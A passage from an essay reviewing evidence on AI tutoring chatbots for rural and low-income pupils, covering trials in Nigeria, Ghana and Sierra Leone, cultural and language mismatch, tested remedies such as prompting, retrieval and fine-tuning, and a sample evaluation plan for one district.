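Rori, the Ghanaian tutor, relies less on language models, which help to interpret pupils' replies. It has more than 500 short maths lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions, and pupils who get stuck receive a hint and then a worked solution. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned five schools to use Rori for an hour a week and six to carry on as usual. Between February and August 2023, pupils with Rori improved by 5.13 marks out of 35 and the others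 by 2.12, an effect size of 0.36. The tutor cost about $5 per pupil.

The Sierra Leone trial is the largest and most recent, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Google and Fab AI asked half the classes to spend two of their four weekly maths lessons with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks guiding questions. After eight weeks, these classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the rest. By the conversion used earlier, a randomly chosen pupil from the Gemini classes would outscore one from the other classes about 57% of the time.

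Google and Fab AI convert this gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, and De Simone and colleagues convert theirs to 1.5 to 2 years. Both conversions imply that pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The figures therefore depend on how slowly pupils ordinarily progress as well as on the chatbot's effect.

### What produced the gains, and who got them

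Part of the Nigerian gain may have come from extra teaching time. The course offered up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher present, while pupils who lost the draw got only their normal lessons. Extra time may also explain part of Rori's effect, since pupils used it for maths practice during a study period. The Sierra Leone trial avoids this problem because Gemini replaced ordinary maths lessons, but the classes that used it also got tablets or computers and a new lesson structure.

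Missing test results add to the uncertainty. Only 64% of the Nigerian pupils who won a place in the draw and 50% of those who lost took the final test. De Simone and colleagues still found a gain when they adjusted for this, but leaving out the largest school cut the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16. However, some pupils who lost the draw got into the sessions anyway, which would make the course look less effective than it was. In a World Bank review of the study, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code and reproduced every table and figure, so a calculation error is unlikely.

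The Ghanaian result is less reliable. About 30% of the Rori group and 20% of the comparison group missed the second test. The analysis also treats 477 pupils as independent, although the researchers randomised only 11 schools, so a change at one or two schools could have affected the result considerably. One author works for Rising Academies, which runs the schools and created Rori.

Google also tested its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The trial's main weakness is its imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

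Stronger pupils gained the most in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The Sierra Leone results imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average in maths, but only about 0.06 for one who started one below. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35, but grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more than poorer pupils, some of whom had barely used a computer before. If rural pupils start with lower marks and less experience of computers, the average results may overstate what they would gain.

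Power and internet failures interrupted both programmes. Floods, teacher strikes and after-school jobs also kept pupils away from the Nigerian course, according to the World Bank blog post *From chalkboards to chatbots*. Attendance averaged 72%. In Sierra Leone, where every school had a trained monitor to charge devices and fix technical problems, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the intended 12 hours.

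### Accents, names and mixed languages

The best evidence on tutors that pupils talk to comes from a city. In *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools*, Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues (2026) watched 23 pupils in four low-fee private schools in Delhi practise English with a chatbot called ChatFriend over six days. They also interviewed the pupils, six teachers and five principals. ChatFriend turns speech into text with OpenAI's Whisper, gets a reply from GPT-4o-mini and reads it aloud.

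The speech recognition misheard nearly every pupil at some point, most often when they used proper names or Hindi words. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when a child is talking about a best friend or favourite sport. It also had trouble with Hindi-accented English, in which "school" may sound like "eschool". Some pupils had been gaining confidence until repeated errors and delays put them off.

The pupils had trouble understanding ChatFriend too. Teachers described its voice as "too fast, with an unfamiliar accent". Pupils asked for a Hindi accent, a speed control and an optional Hindi translation. Their schools are officially English-medium, but the teachers mostly speak Hindi in class, so pupils are used to switching between the two. ChatFriend was supposed to help when pupils asked for something in Hindi, but it sometimes misinterpreted or blocked sentences that mixed Hindi and English.

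ChatFriend's English may also have been too difficult. The prompt specified elementary or middle school language, but the replies averaged 12th grade on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, compared with 2nd grade for the pupils' own English. The 12th-grade figure may be too high, because the score depends heavily on where the software splits sentences. A 29-word reply, roughly ChatFriend's average length, with 1.3 syllables per word would score about 11 as one sentence but only about 5 as two. But teachers also said the messages were too long, and the pupils' own turns averaged about five words.

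Despite these problems, pupils became more willing to speak English. Of the 17 who took part on at least five days, 5 spoke mainly English on the first day and 13 on the fifth. The study had no comparison group and did not test learning, and a researcher was always in the room. It contains little about cultural examples beyond pupils' wish to talk about more subjects, including food, gaming and careers.

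Teachers in Sierra Leone gave more direct, though limited, evidence of a cultural mismatch. One explained that local teachers praise a correct answer by asking the class to clap. When Gemini wrote "Exactly!", some pupils asked what it meant, and the teacher had to explain that it was praise. Another teacher said Gemini offered to switch to Krio, a language widely spoken in the country, and then taught the laws of indices in it. The teacher was impressed enough to take a screenshot, but the trial did not assess the quality of the Krio.

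Google and Fab AI sorted the teachers' comments into 43 topics. Only one concerned cultural expectations, and only the teacher who talked about praise had raised it, while 11 teachers mentioned pupils' weak reading and writing. This is modest evidence that foreign content was not a prominent problem in these maths lessons. But pupils may have noticed things their teachers did not, and the training had shown teachers how to mention Sierra Leone in their prompts.

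### Which language rural learners choose

A rural learner's preferred language is not always obvious. Moletsane, Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive Mobile Learning*, studied 2,931 people who took a radio course from Yiya, the Ugandan organisation that also built AirVoice. Learners listened to half-hour broadcasts, answered multiple-choice questions on basic phones and built a solar-powered food dryer. When they registered, they chose Leb-lango, English or a hybrid that let them switch between the two.

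| Where the learner lived | Leb-lango | Hybrid | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village or refugee settlement | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Town or city | 14% | 46% | 40% |

Village learners chose Leb-lango more than twice as often as urban learners did, but two-thirds of the village learners still wanted at least some English. Choices differed more by schooling: 52% of those who had not gone beyond lower primary school chose Leb-lango, compared with only 4% of those who had reached upper secondary. An operator that set a tutor to the local language for every village would get many learners' preferences wrong. Learners were not asked why they chose as they did, so the study can't separate comfort with a language from its value for exams or jobs.

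Learners registered for English sometimes tuned in to the Leb-lango broadcast as well, perhaps to hear a difficult idea explained again. This is a good reason to let learners switch languages during a lesson, which is easier with a chatbot than with scheduled radio broadcasts.

The test results are harder to interpret because learners chose their own groups. Among those who attempted most of the course, the Leb-lango group started with lower scores (44% against 51% for the other two groups) but improved faster. When Moletsane and colleagues matched learners on first-week scores, the final exam averages were 56% for Leb-lango and 61% for English. Once they also allowed for schooling and location, the difference was not statistically significant. Prior schooling and early scores predicted the results better than language did.

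Some technical terms had no common equivalent in Leb-lango, so the translators chose rarer or more complex words to keep the science accurate. A chatbot would face the same difficulty, probably with little Leb-lango text to learn from and no group of translators to agree on a term.

The food dryer also shows that local content does not depend on a local language. The project was just as local for learners taking the course in English as for those taking it in Leb-lango, because many families in the area grow their own food and learners built the dryer from materials found nearby.

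### What the test scores leave out

None of the three trials recorded where the chatbot set its examples, compared pupils' values before and after, or measured the range of viewpoints pupils met. The learning gains so far don't show whether the chatbots were culturally narrow, but they support the earlier argument that even a narrow chatbot can improve on what pupils would otherwise have.

The trials also didn't compare chatbots with more and less local content. Everyone on the Nigerian course got prompts with familiar names and customs, so nobody knows whether these contributed to the gain in English. A third group using the same prompts without the local details would help answer that. The multiple-choice test can't show whether Copilot encouraged pupils to drop expressions that are normal in Nigerian English, as the small models did when they rewrote emails and articles.

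The Sierra Leone trial recorded 113,344 messages, and Google and Fab AI used another Gemini model to classify them by topic, the pupil's aim and the type of help Gemini gave. The same method could count the currencies, foods, personal names and settings in the examples those messages contain. Researchers could then compare classes whose teachers named Sierra Leone in the prompt with classes whose teachers did not, although those teachers might differ in other ways.

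Google DeepMind has more trials under way and plans to extend them to other countries. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) lists metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and "relational intelligence" as subjects for closer study. Studying these would not show whether pupils encounter a narrower or wider range of examples and views.

### What a teacher in the room may correct

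Teachers can correct problems that they see and recognise. In Sierra Leone, they explained unfamiliar praise and told pupils to retype the lesson topic when Gemini changed the subject. In Nigeria, teachers began the course by warning pupils that Copilot could be biased or wrong. Similar warnings did not help in the Cornell experiments on writing assistants, so correcting particular examples may work better than general advice.

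Differences between the chatbot's answers can also benefit a class. Five of the Sierra Leone teachers said pupils got different responses on different tablets, which made it harder to guide the whole class. But if one tablet shows a view or example that the others lack, pupils can share it with everyone in a discussion at the end of the lesson.

However, no teacher can check every reply. The Sierra Leone classes averaged more than 300 messages an hour each. If half came from Gemini, a teacher would have had to read two or three replies a minute while also helping pupils who were calling out. One teacher said it was difficult to keep control of the class during these sessions.

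Omissions are harder to correct than mistakes. A teacher who doesn't know that historians disagree about an event can't point out that the chatbot has given only one side. One of the Nigerian pupils said in the World Bank's blog post that AI can be "anything you want it to be, depending on the prompt you write", but pupils can ask for other views only if they know that some are missing.

The teacher may also rely on the same chatbot. In the Sierra Leone focus groups, 13 teachers said they prepared lessons with Gemini, and 12 said it had added to their own knowledge. One had learned the term "placeholder" for the zero in a number such as 507. Another used AI to research subjects outside their own and said people now thought this teacher knew everything. This helps where books and colleagues are scarce, but it makes the teacher a less independent check on what the chatbot leaves out.

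*Empowering Educators and Learners in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kinoti, 2026) describes a partnership that Google announced in November 2026 with Fab AI, Google.org and the Gates Foundation. It will give educators in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa training and tools based on Gemma. Gemma models are open, so other organisations can download and adapt them, for example by fine-tuning them on local material. Tools for educators let a teacher change an unsuitable example before pupils see it, but they could also bring a model's default cultural assumptions into lessons for pupils who have never used a chatbot.

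## Remedies that have been tested

The cheapest remedy is to change the lesson without changing the chatbot. More expensive remedies include rewriting the chatbot's instructions, giving it local documents to use, or training it on local data. Most tests measured the chatbot's answers, and hardly any involved rural pupils.

### Reasoning together before asking

Qadir and Khan tested their idea that students should discuss a question before consulting AI in two 50-minute sessions in each of two engineering courses in Qatar. In the computer networks course, the topic was the ethics of the internet. Pairs of students wrote down questions, and groups of four or five sorted them and picked the most thought-provoking. Each group then consulted a chatbot, using a prompt that had to begin "Summarize multiple perspectives on". Later, the groups drew a diagram leading from technical facts to human consequences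 and asked the chatbot what they had missed.

Of the 140 students who filled in the questionnaire, 50% preferred group work with AI to other ways of learning, and 29% preferred AI alone. About 90% thought that the timing of the consultation mattered at least sometimes. But the study had no comparison group and relied on students' own reports, so it tested only whether students liked the method. Its value against cultural narrowness has been proposed but not yet tested.

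One comment shows how the method could work. A student objected that ChatGPT's examples of internet shutdowns came from Iran and Turkmenistan and left out those in Gaza. The student could spot the gap only because they already knew about the shutdowns in Gaza. Village children might likewise catch a mistake about planting, but they would have little knowledge with which to check a chatbot's account of the French Revolution.

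The method takes class time but needs only one device per group, so it suits schools with few devices. It mainly widens the range of viewpoints, though it can also bring in local knowledge if the pupils have it.

### Asking for several cultures in the prompt

Changing the system prompt is almost as cheap, since the model only has to read some extra text with each message. Cultural prompting moves a model's survey answers towards those of the country named, and works better in newer models. Its effect on a model's writing seems shallower. In the writing study by Agarwal and colleagues, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were non-Indian, but all were Indian when the prompt said that the user was Indian. The descriptions still sounded like a tourist brochure, with "spices that tell a story", and people's finished texts were hardly any closer to unaided Indian writing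 (0.578 on the similarity scale with the prompt, 0.575 without). The prompt may still be enough for a percentage problem, which needs a familiar food but no description of it.

An operator can also ask for several cultures at once. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*, tested this under the name "multiplexity", a term from Islamic scholarship for the view that knowledge has several layers and sources. They put 47 questions on subjects from mathematics to ethics to three kinds of system:

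- a plain model with no special instructions
- the same model with a system prompt explaining multiplexity and asking for an outlook that respects many traditions
- a team of "agents", which are copies of GPT-4o with different instructions, each answering from one culture, plus another copy that merged their answers

GPT-4o then listed every reference to a culture in the answers, sorting them into Western, Eastern, Islamic, African, Latin American, Indigenous, South Asian and other. The diversity score takes the sum from the Hill–Shannon formula, with p as each category's share of the references, and divides it by its highest possible value for eight categories:

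diversity = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln 8

The score is 0% if all the references are to one culture and 100% if the eight categories have equal shares.

| Model | Plain | Multiplexity prompt | Merged agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 28% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 13% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 11% | not tested |

If 99.3% of the references were to one culture and 0.7% to another, the score would be 2%. Even at the higher score of 28%, one culture could still account for 88.5% of the references and each of the others for about 1.6%. The prompt alone therefore left the answers very uneven.

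The 98% is not very impressive, because the researchers gave each cultural agent the same number of words and told the merging agent to combine all the answers, which made an even spread close to guaranteed. The same model, GPT-4o, wrote, merged and scored the answers, and no learners took part.

### Whether an even spread helps a learner

For many school questions, an even spread is the wrong target. At least 15 of the 47 questions were on mathematics, optimisation or laboratory work. A pupil who asks for 15% of 200 needs one method and perhaps one familiar example, and eight cultural references would get in the way. Mushtaq and colleagues seem to have noticed this problem, because they told their Islamic agent to avoid direct cultural references on technical subjects unless they were relevant, but the diversity score has no such exception.

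Equal shares also work poorly for history or ethics. Suppose a Ghanaian pupil asks who should own farmland and gets a 200-word answer divided equally among the eight categories. About 25 words would be on Africa, and possibly none on Ghana. The categories also overlap, since a pupil in Bangladesh could belong to both the Islamic and the South Asian ones. Each category also covers hundreds of millions of people who disagree with one another.

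Agarwal and colleagues cite a more useful distinction from Sorensen and colleagues, who describe three ways a model can handle disagreement. It can set out the range of views in every answer, take whichever view the user asks for, or give views in proportion to how many people hold them. A tutor using the first approach to discuss farmland could describe private, family and communal ownership and the arguments for each. This would teach the pupil more than an answer that goes continent by continent, though it might score lower for diversity.

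Mushtaq and colleagues also measured whether the answers were positive, neutral or negative about each culture. The merged answers were mostly positive and never negative. The researchers count this as a success, but a history tutor that never said anything negative about a culture would have trouble explaining slavery or caste.

A tutor that uses one agent for each category and another to merge their answers needs at least nine model calls per question, and a caller on a basic phone has to wait for all of them. An operator could get much of the benefit by asking one model for the main positions, and only on disputed questions. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches with learners.

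### Retrieval from local sources

Retrieval takes more work than a prompt because someone has to collect and prepare the documents, but it can still be fairly quick. *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days* (2026) describes a small team that used non-expert labour to turn a semester of applied mathematics notes into a tutor in three days. The paper also warns that plain retrieval isn't enough for a weak model, which can receive the right definition and still fail to apply it.

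Some evidence suggests that retrieval keeps a model closer to the syllabus. *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (2025) found that questions were more reliable when the model worked from curriculum notes. Without the notes, the model generated a question that required only the definition of a type of number, whereas with them it generated one about a worked example that pupils would have studied. The study tested the questions but involved no classes.

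The best field evidence comes from the southern Indian state of Karnataka, although the tool there plans lessons for teachers and does not tutor pupils. In *Shiksha Copilot*, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) studied the tool's use by 1,043 teachers in 757 government schools, most of them short of equipment and materials. GPT-4o drafted lesson plans in English from passages in the school textbooks, and another model translated them into Kannada, the state's main language. A team of 23 people, mostly teachers, corrected the plans before release.

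The correctors changed 4.1% of the text blocks in the English plans, mainly to fix formatting. In the 26 Kannada plans analysed, the correctors changed 94.4% of the blocks, nearly always because of the language. Retrieval had supplied the right content, but it could not make the translation sound like a Kannada textbook. The translation used a word for eyeglasses where the lesson needed mirrors, and "freedom fight" where Kannada textbooks say "freedom struggle".

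Teachers liked the local examples, such as an explanation of rust that used the salty air on Karnataka's coast. But some said that examples from unfamiliar parts of the state meant little to their pupils, and others wanted references to the pupils' own neighbourhoods. Dennison and colleagues attributed these complaints to the system's design, which was meant to cover the whole state. Teachers reported saving about two hours a week on planning, but the study did not test pupils. The organisation behind the tool funded it with charitable grants and gave only 146 teachers the full set of AI features, partly to control the cost.

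A trial in Rajasthan set out to measure learning. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics trials, researchers randomly assigned 22 government schools to revise for exams with a custom chatbot aligned to the curriculum and 21 to a control group. Teachers used the chatbot on classroom smartboards, and the trial ended in March 2026. The trial tested these elements together, so even a clear gain would not show how much the local material contributed.

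#### When few local documents exist

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared two sources of cultural information for language models, a purpose-built collection and live web search. The collection combined four large datasets about cultures, but 19% and 25% of the entries in two of them were about the United States. On everyday questions about Ethiopia, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.3% right on its own, 62.9% with the best version of the collection and 74.2% with web search.

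One question asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. Without help, Gemini chose Real Madrid. With web search, it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club. Some versions using the collection also answered correctly, although none of the retrieved passages mentioned the club. In one version, the only passage was about sport in Ethiopia in general. The researchers suggest that it steered the model away from answers from other countries, in which case retrieval acted as a kind of cultural prompt.

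In another test, web search made Gemini pick stereotyped nationalities considerably more often. The model had to guess the nationality of, say, "a fighter" from four options, and the only correct response was to express uncertainty. The researchers also asked nine people from each of ten countries to rate stories set in their own country. Neither kind of retrieval significantly affected how culturally informed the stories seemed, partly because Gemini with search sometimes summarised the subject instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings.

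Retrieval therefore mainly improves a chatbot's knowledge of a place. It can also widen the range of claims, but probably not if the collection is a single state textbook. It helps least in the places that need it most, because little has been written about them. If nobody has recorded a village's planting calendar and market measures, the collection can't include them, and a search engine will probably return something about a better-documented place. In such villages, people must first be paid to write the material.

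### Local data and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. For small models, finding enough good local text is now a bigger obstacle than computing power. *Gurukul AI* (2026) reports using a single A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on material based on India's national textbooks.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* works around this shortage by building training data from dictionaries. It cites estimates that 95% of the world's 7,000 or so languages lack enough text to train a language model but that 75% have a dictionary. The team collected 194,792 dictionary entries in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Lingala, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Yoruba and Zulu, and native speakers checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the entries to write 37,695 tutoring conversations. It also wrote the better answer in each of 31,034 pairs, while smaller models wrote the worse one.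 The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on both sets.

GPT-5.2 scored the results for adherence to the request, completeness as teaching, linguistic and cultural accuracy, and coherence. Llama's average score rose from 58.5% to 69.9%, and Gemma's from 59.9% to 65.9%. The gains ranged from 2 points for Gemma in Swahili to 15.5 for Llama in Amharic.

These are real improvements on the test, but they are weak evidence of reduced cultural narrowness. The published averages combine all four criteria, so they don't show how much of the gain was cultural. Gemini wrote the training conversations and the answers the models learned to prefer, so any cultural notes beyond the dictionary came from Gemini's own training. The test questions came from the same process, so some of the gain may reflect practice with their style.

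The models are also designed for English-speaking beginners, teaching them African languages in English. They cannot yet help an Oromo-speaking child in rural Ethiopia learn science. The team plans to generate materials in the African languages themselves.

#### Regional models that know less about their region

Agarwal and colleagues' study of Indian models illustrates the risk of using training data that are local only in language. The researchers used 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs to compare four of the six models with the global models they were built from.

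| Global model and its Indian version | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Gajendra-7B | 57% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B, Airavata-7B | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma-7B, Aryabhatta-8B | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B, Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

Only one model improved. The largest drop was on an etiquette test, in which the models had to classify whether someone's behaviour was acceptable in India. Sarvam-M got 35% right, barely better than guessing among three options, while the Mistral model it came from got 61%. In one example, a guest passes the salt using only her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful. Mistral classified this as unacceptable, but Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable.

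The etiquette test had only 29 Indian questions, so a 26-point fall amounts to seven or eight of them. The researchers repeated each question many times, which measures each model's answers more reliably but doesn't make the 29 questions representative of Indian manners. All the Indian models were also fairly small. The result shows that regional training doesn't reliably add local knowledge, but it is too weak to show that such training usually destroys it.

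The likely cause is the training data. Gajendra, Airavata and a third model, Nanda, learned to follow instructions mostly from English examples that software had translated into Hindi or other Indian languages. Translating an example about a barbecue doesn't change its subject. During the writing study, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue to a participant who was describing India's Independence Day. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that better models will need large amounts of text written by local people, especially in pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage.

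Fine-tuning on translated text can therefore improve a model's competence in a language without changing its knowledge, values or range. Better data might improve all four, but no test has yet shown this for a tutoring chatbot.

### Tests that local people write and mark

Operators need a test that reflects local conditions to tell whether any of these changes worked. Some groups have begun by asking communities what to test. *UPDESH* (2025), a project on training data for Indian languages, worked with a non-profit organisation to collect 4,399 questions in 11 languages of the kind local people ask, including requests for help with teaching and choosing a career. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which covered health chatbots in India, also consulted civil-society groups on the marking criteria.

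Peters and colleagues held eight day-long participatory workshops on health chatbots with Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain. Half were for health and computing professionals and half for other people, and the researchers paid everyone at the national minimum wage. Participants told stories about how they discuss health before anyone mentioned chatbots, so they remained free to conclude that technology was the wrong answer. A district could begin the same way, by asking families who teaches their children about weather, money or illness before showing them a tutoring chatbot.

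Expert approval is a weaker test. *Arapai* (2026) describes a mathematics tutor for Uganda that works offline. Observers at four national events, including secondary teachers and university staff, confirmed that it matched the national curriculum. The developers plan to test it with students next.

#### Automatic judges

Human marking is slow, so developers often use a language model instead, but the evidence on whether this works for cultural questions is mixed. *CURE* (2025) reports the most favourable result. Three trained people and an automatic judge marked 400 answers about cultural situations, and the judge's marks correlated with the human ones at 0.72 to 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Over a third of the 78 serious disagreements involved distinctions between subgroups, the kind most likely to matter for a rural minority.

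Other results are worse. In *DIWALI* (2025), models adapted mathematics texts to Indian culture, a task much like rewriting a word problem for a village school. Two small automatic judges rated the adapted texts as more culturally relevant than five human raters did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared 42 judges with about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages. According to its title, agreement among the judges "is not human alignment", so using a second judge to confirm the first may create false confidence in the ratings.

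*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) shows that how well language models judge cultural content can depend on the community. People from five African communities rated AI-generated stories about their own cultures, and five language models rated the same stories. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no model's ratings reliably tracked the community's. The models were also too generous or too harsh by different amounts in different communities. Correlation alone would miss this, because a model that rated every story ten points higher than the community did would correlate perfectly with the community and still pass stories that its members would fail.

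Human raters disagree too. In that study, their agreement ranged from 0.81 for Hausa stories to 0.33 for Xichangana ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low Xichangana figure need not reflect careless rating, since the raters gave nearly all the stories poor marks and differed mainly over which were slightly less poor. A developer who discarded their ratings as unreliable would lose the study's clearest criticism of the stories.

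The marking rules can matter as much as the choice of marker. In their test of Indian regional customs, Madhusudan and colleagues instructed the automatic judge to give full marks only if every detail in an answer also appeared in the reference answer. This rule is reasonable for testing precise knowledge, but in a tutor it would penalise an answer that named the local festival and then mentioned how people celebrate elsewhere.

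### Objections to localisation

Because "local" can mean several things, a tutor that passes local tests may still behave in undesirable ways, for example by stereotyping. Web search made Gemini more likely to guess nationality from a stereotype, and a prompt about Indian users led to descriptions of Indian food that read like a menu for foreigners. Replacing labels with specific facts doesn't remove the danger, because a model can overuse a correct fact. Testers have to read many answers together to notice this.

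A more serious objection is that localisation may replace a foreign default with the view of a national majority or a government. A ministry that approves the textbooks also decides what a tutor can retrieve from them. If the books omit a famine or describe a minority's religion as superstition, retrieval will make the chatbot more likely to do the same. A less local model might have mentioned the famine. This is a strong reason to treat subjects differently. A tutor can sensibly follow the state textbook on the order in which to teach fractions, but it needs other sources as well for disputed history.

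Agarwal and colleagues suggest that local charities, universities and civil-society groups maintain small collections of cultural examples and norms, and decide who may use them. This would spread control, though local organisations have their own hierarchies. A council of older men, for example, may describe a district's customs accurately but leave out what its young women think of them. Paying people from several groups to contribute, and publishing their disagreements, would help more than searching for a single authentic local view.

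Localisation could also confine rural pupils to village examples. Some Karnataka teachers thought the emphasis on their own state reduced the attention given to national and global perspectives, although most considered this a minor problem that they could fix themselves. A pupil working alone can't fix it as easily. A child who has seen percentages only in the price of onions may be less prepared for an exam question about a bank loan, and may never hear about work that nobody in the village does. A tutor can introduce an idea with onions and then apply it to the loan. Developers therefore need to set both a minimum and a maximum for how local the examples should be.

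### An illustrative evaluation plan for one district

The following plan is for an imaginary district, and its numbers are invented, so a real district would have to adjust them. The district wants to offer a tutoring chatbot to pupils in grades 6 to 8. Most families there speak one language, and a sizeable minority speak another. Teachers collect questions from pupils in several villages, keeping the original wording, and the chatbot answers them with the same system prompt it will have when pupils use it.

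| What the questions test | Questions | Answers to mark | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language: curriculum questions, half in each local language | 100 | 100 | 90 clear and correct, with at least 43 of 50 in each language |
| Knowledge: local facts, such as market measures and planting months | 100 | 100 | 90 correct, and no wrong emergency or health advice |
| Examples: requests for explanations that name no place | 100 | 100 | 80 with a setting that pupils would understand, and no more than 40 about farming |
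| Values and range: questions that divide people in the district | 20 | 200 (10 per question) | Every main position appears in at least 3 of the 10 answers for 16 of the 20 questions, and no more than 10 answers dismiss a view without a reason |

A hundred questions of each type give a rough but useful estimate. If 90 of 100 answers pass, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If 18 of 20 pass, it could be from about 70% to 97%. Generic examples pass because a pupil can understand a problem about an unnamed shop, though they did not pass in the test on Nepal's curriculum.

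Before seeing any answers to the disputed questions, the raters list the main positions on each question, including at least one that the minority holds. A question might be whether bought fertiliser is better than manure, or whether girls should board at a distant secondary school. A position that the chatbot mentions in half its answers has about a 95% chance of reaching the pass mark of 3 answers out of 10, while one that it mentions in a tenth of its answers has only a 7% chance. The chatbot gets no credit for agreeing with the local majority.

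Nine paid raters mark the answers. Six are from the majority, three are from the minority, and none are from the team that built the tutor. At least five are teachers, and the others include parents and former pupils. Three people mark each answer, one of them always from the minority, and an answer passes if two of the three approve. The 500 answers need 1,500 marks, which at three minutes each take 75 hours, or a little over eight hours per rater. The district also publishes the minority raters' marks separately, because the other two raters could outvote the minority rater every time.

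Simple agreement between raters can mislead. If two raters each passed 90% of the answers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For these raters, 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The plan's target is 0.6. If a group of questions scores below that, the raters meet to discuss them before anyone drops a question or a rater, because they may disagree about the district rather than the marking.

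To find out whether a remedy worked, the raters also mark answers from the chatbot without the remedy, mixed in at random and unlabelled. This doubles the work to 150 hours. An automatic judge can later do routine checks if it agrees with the raters on at least 90% of answers in each language and its overall pass rate is within five percentage points of theirs. It must also fail most of the answers the raters failed, because a judge that passed everything could meet the first two conditions.

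The district keeps 100 of the first 300 questions secret from the developer, so nobody can tune the chatbot to them. Whenever the company replaces the underlying model, three raters each spend five hours marking new answers to these questions.
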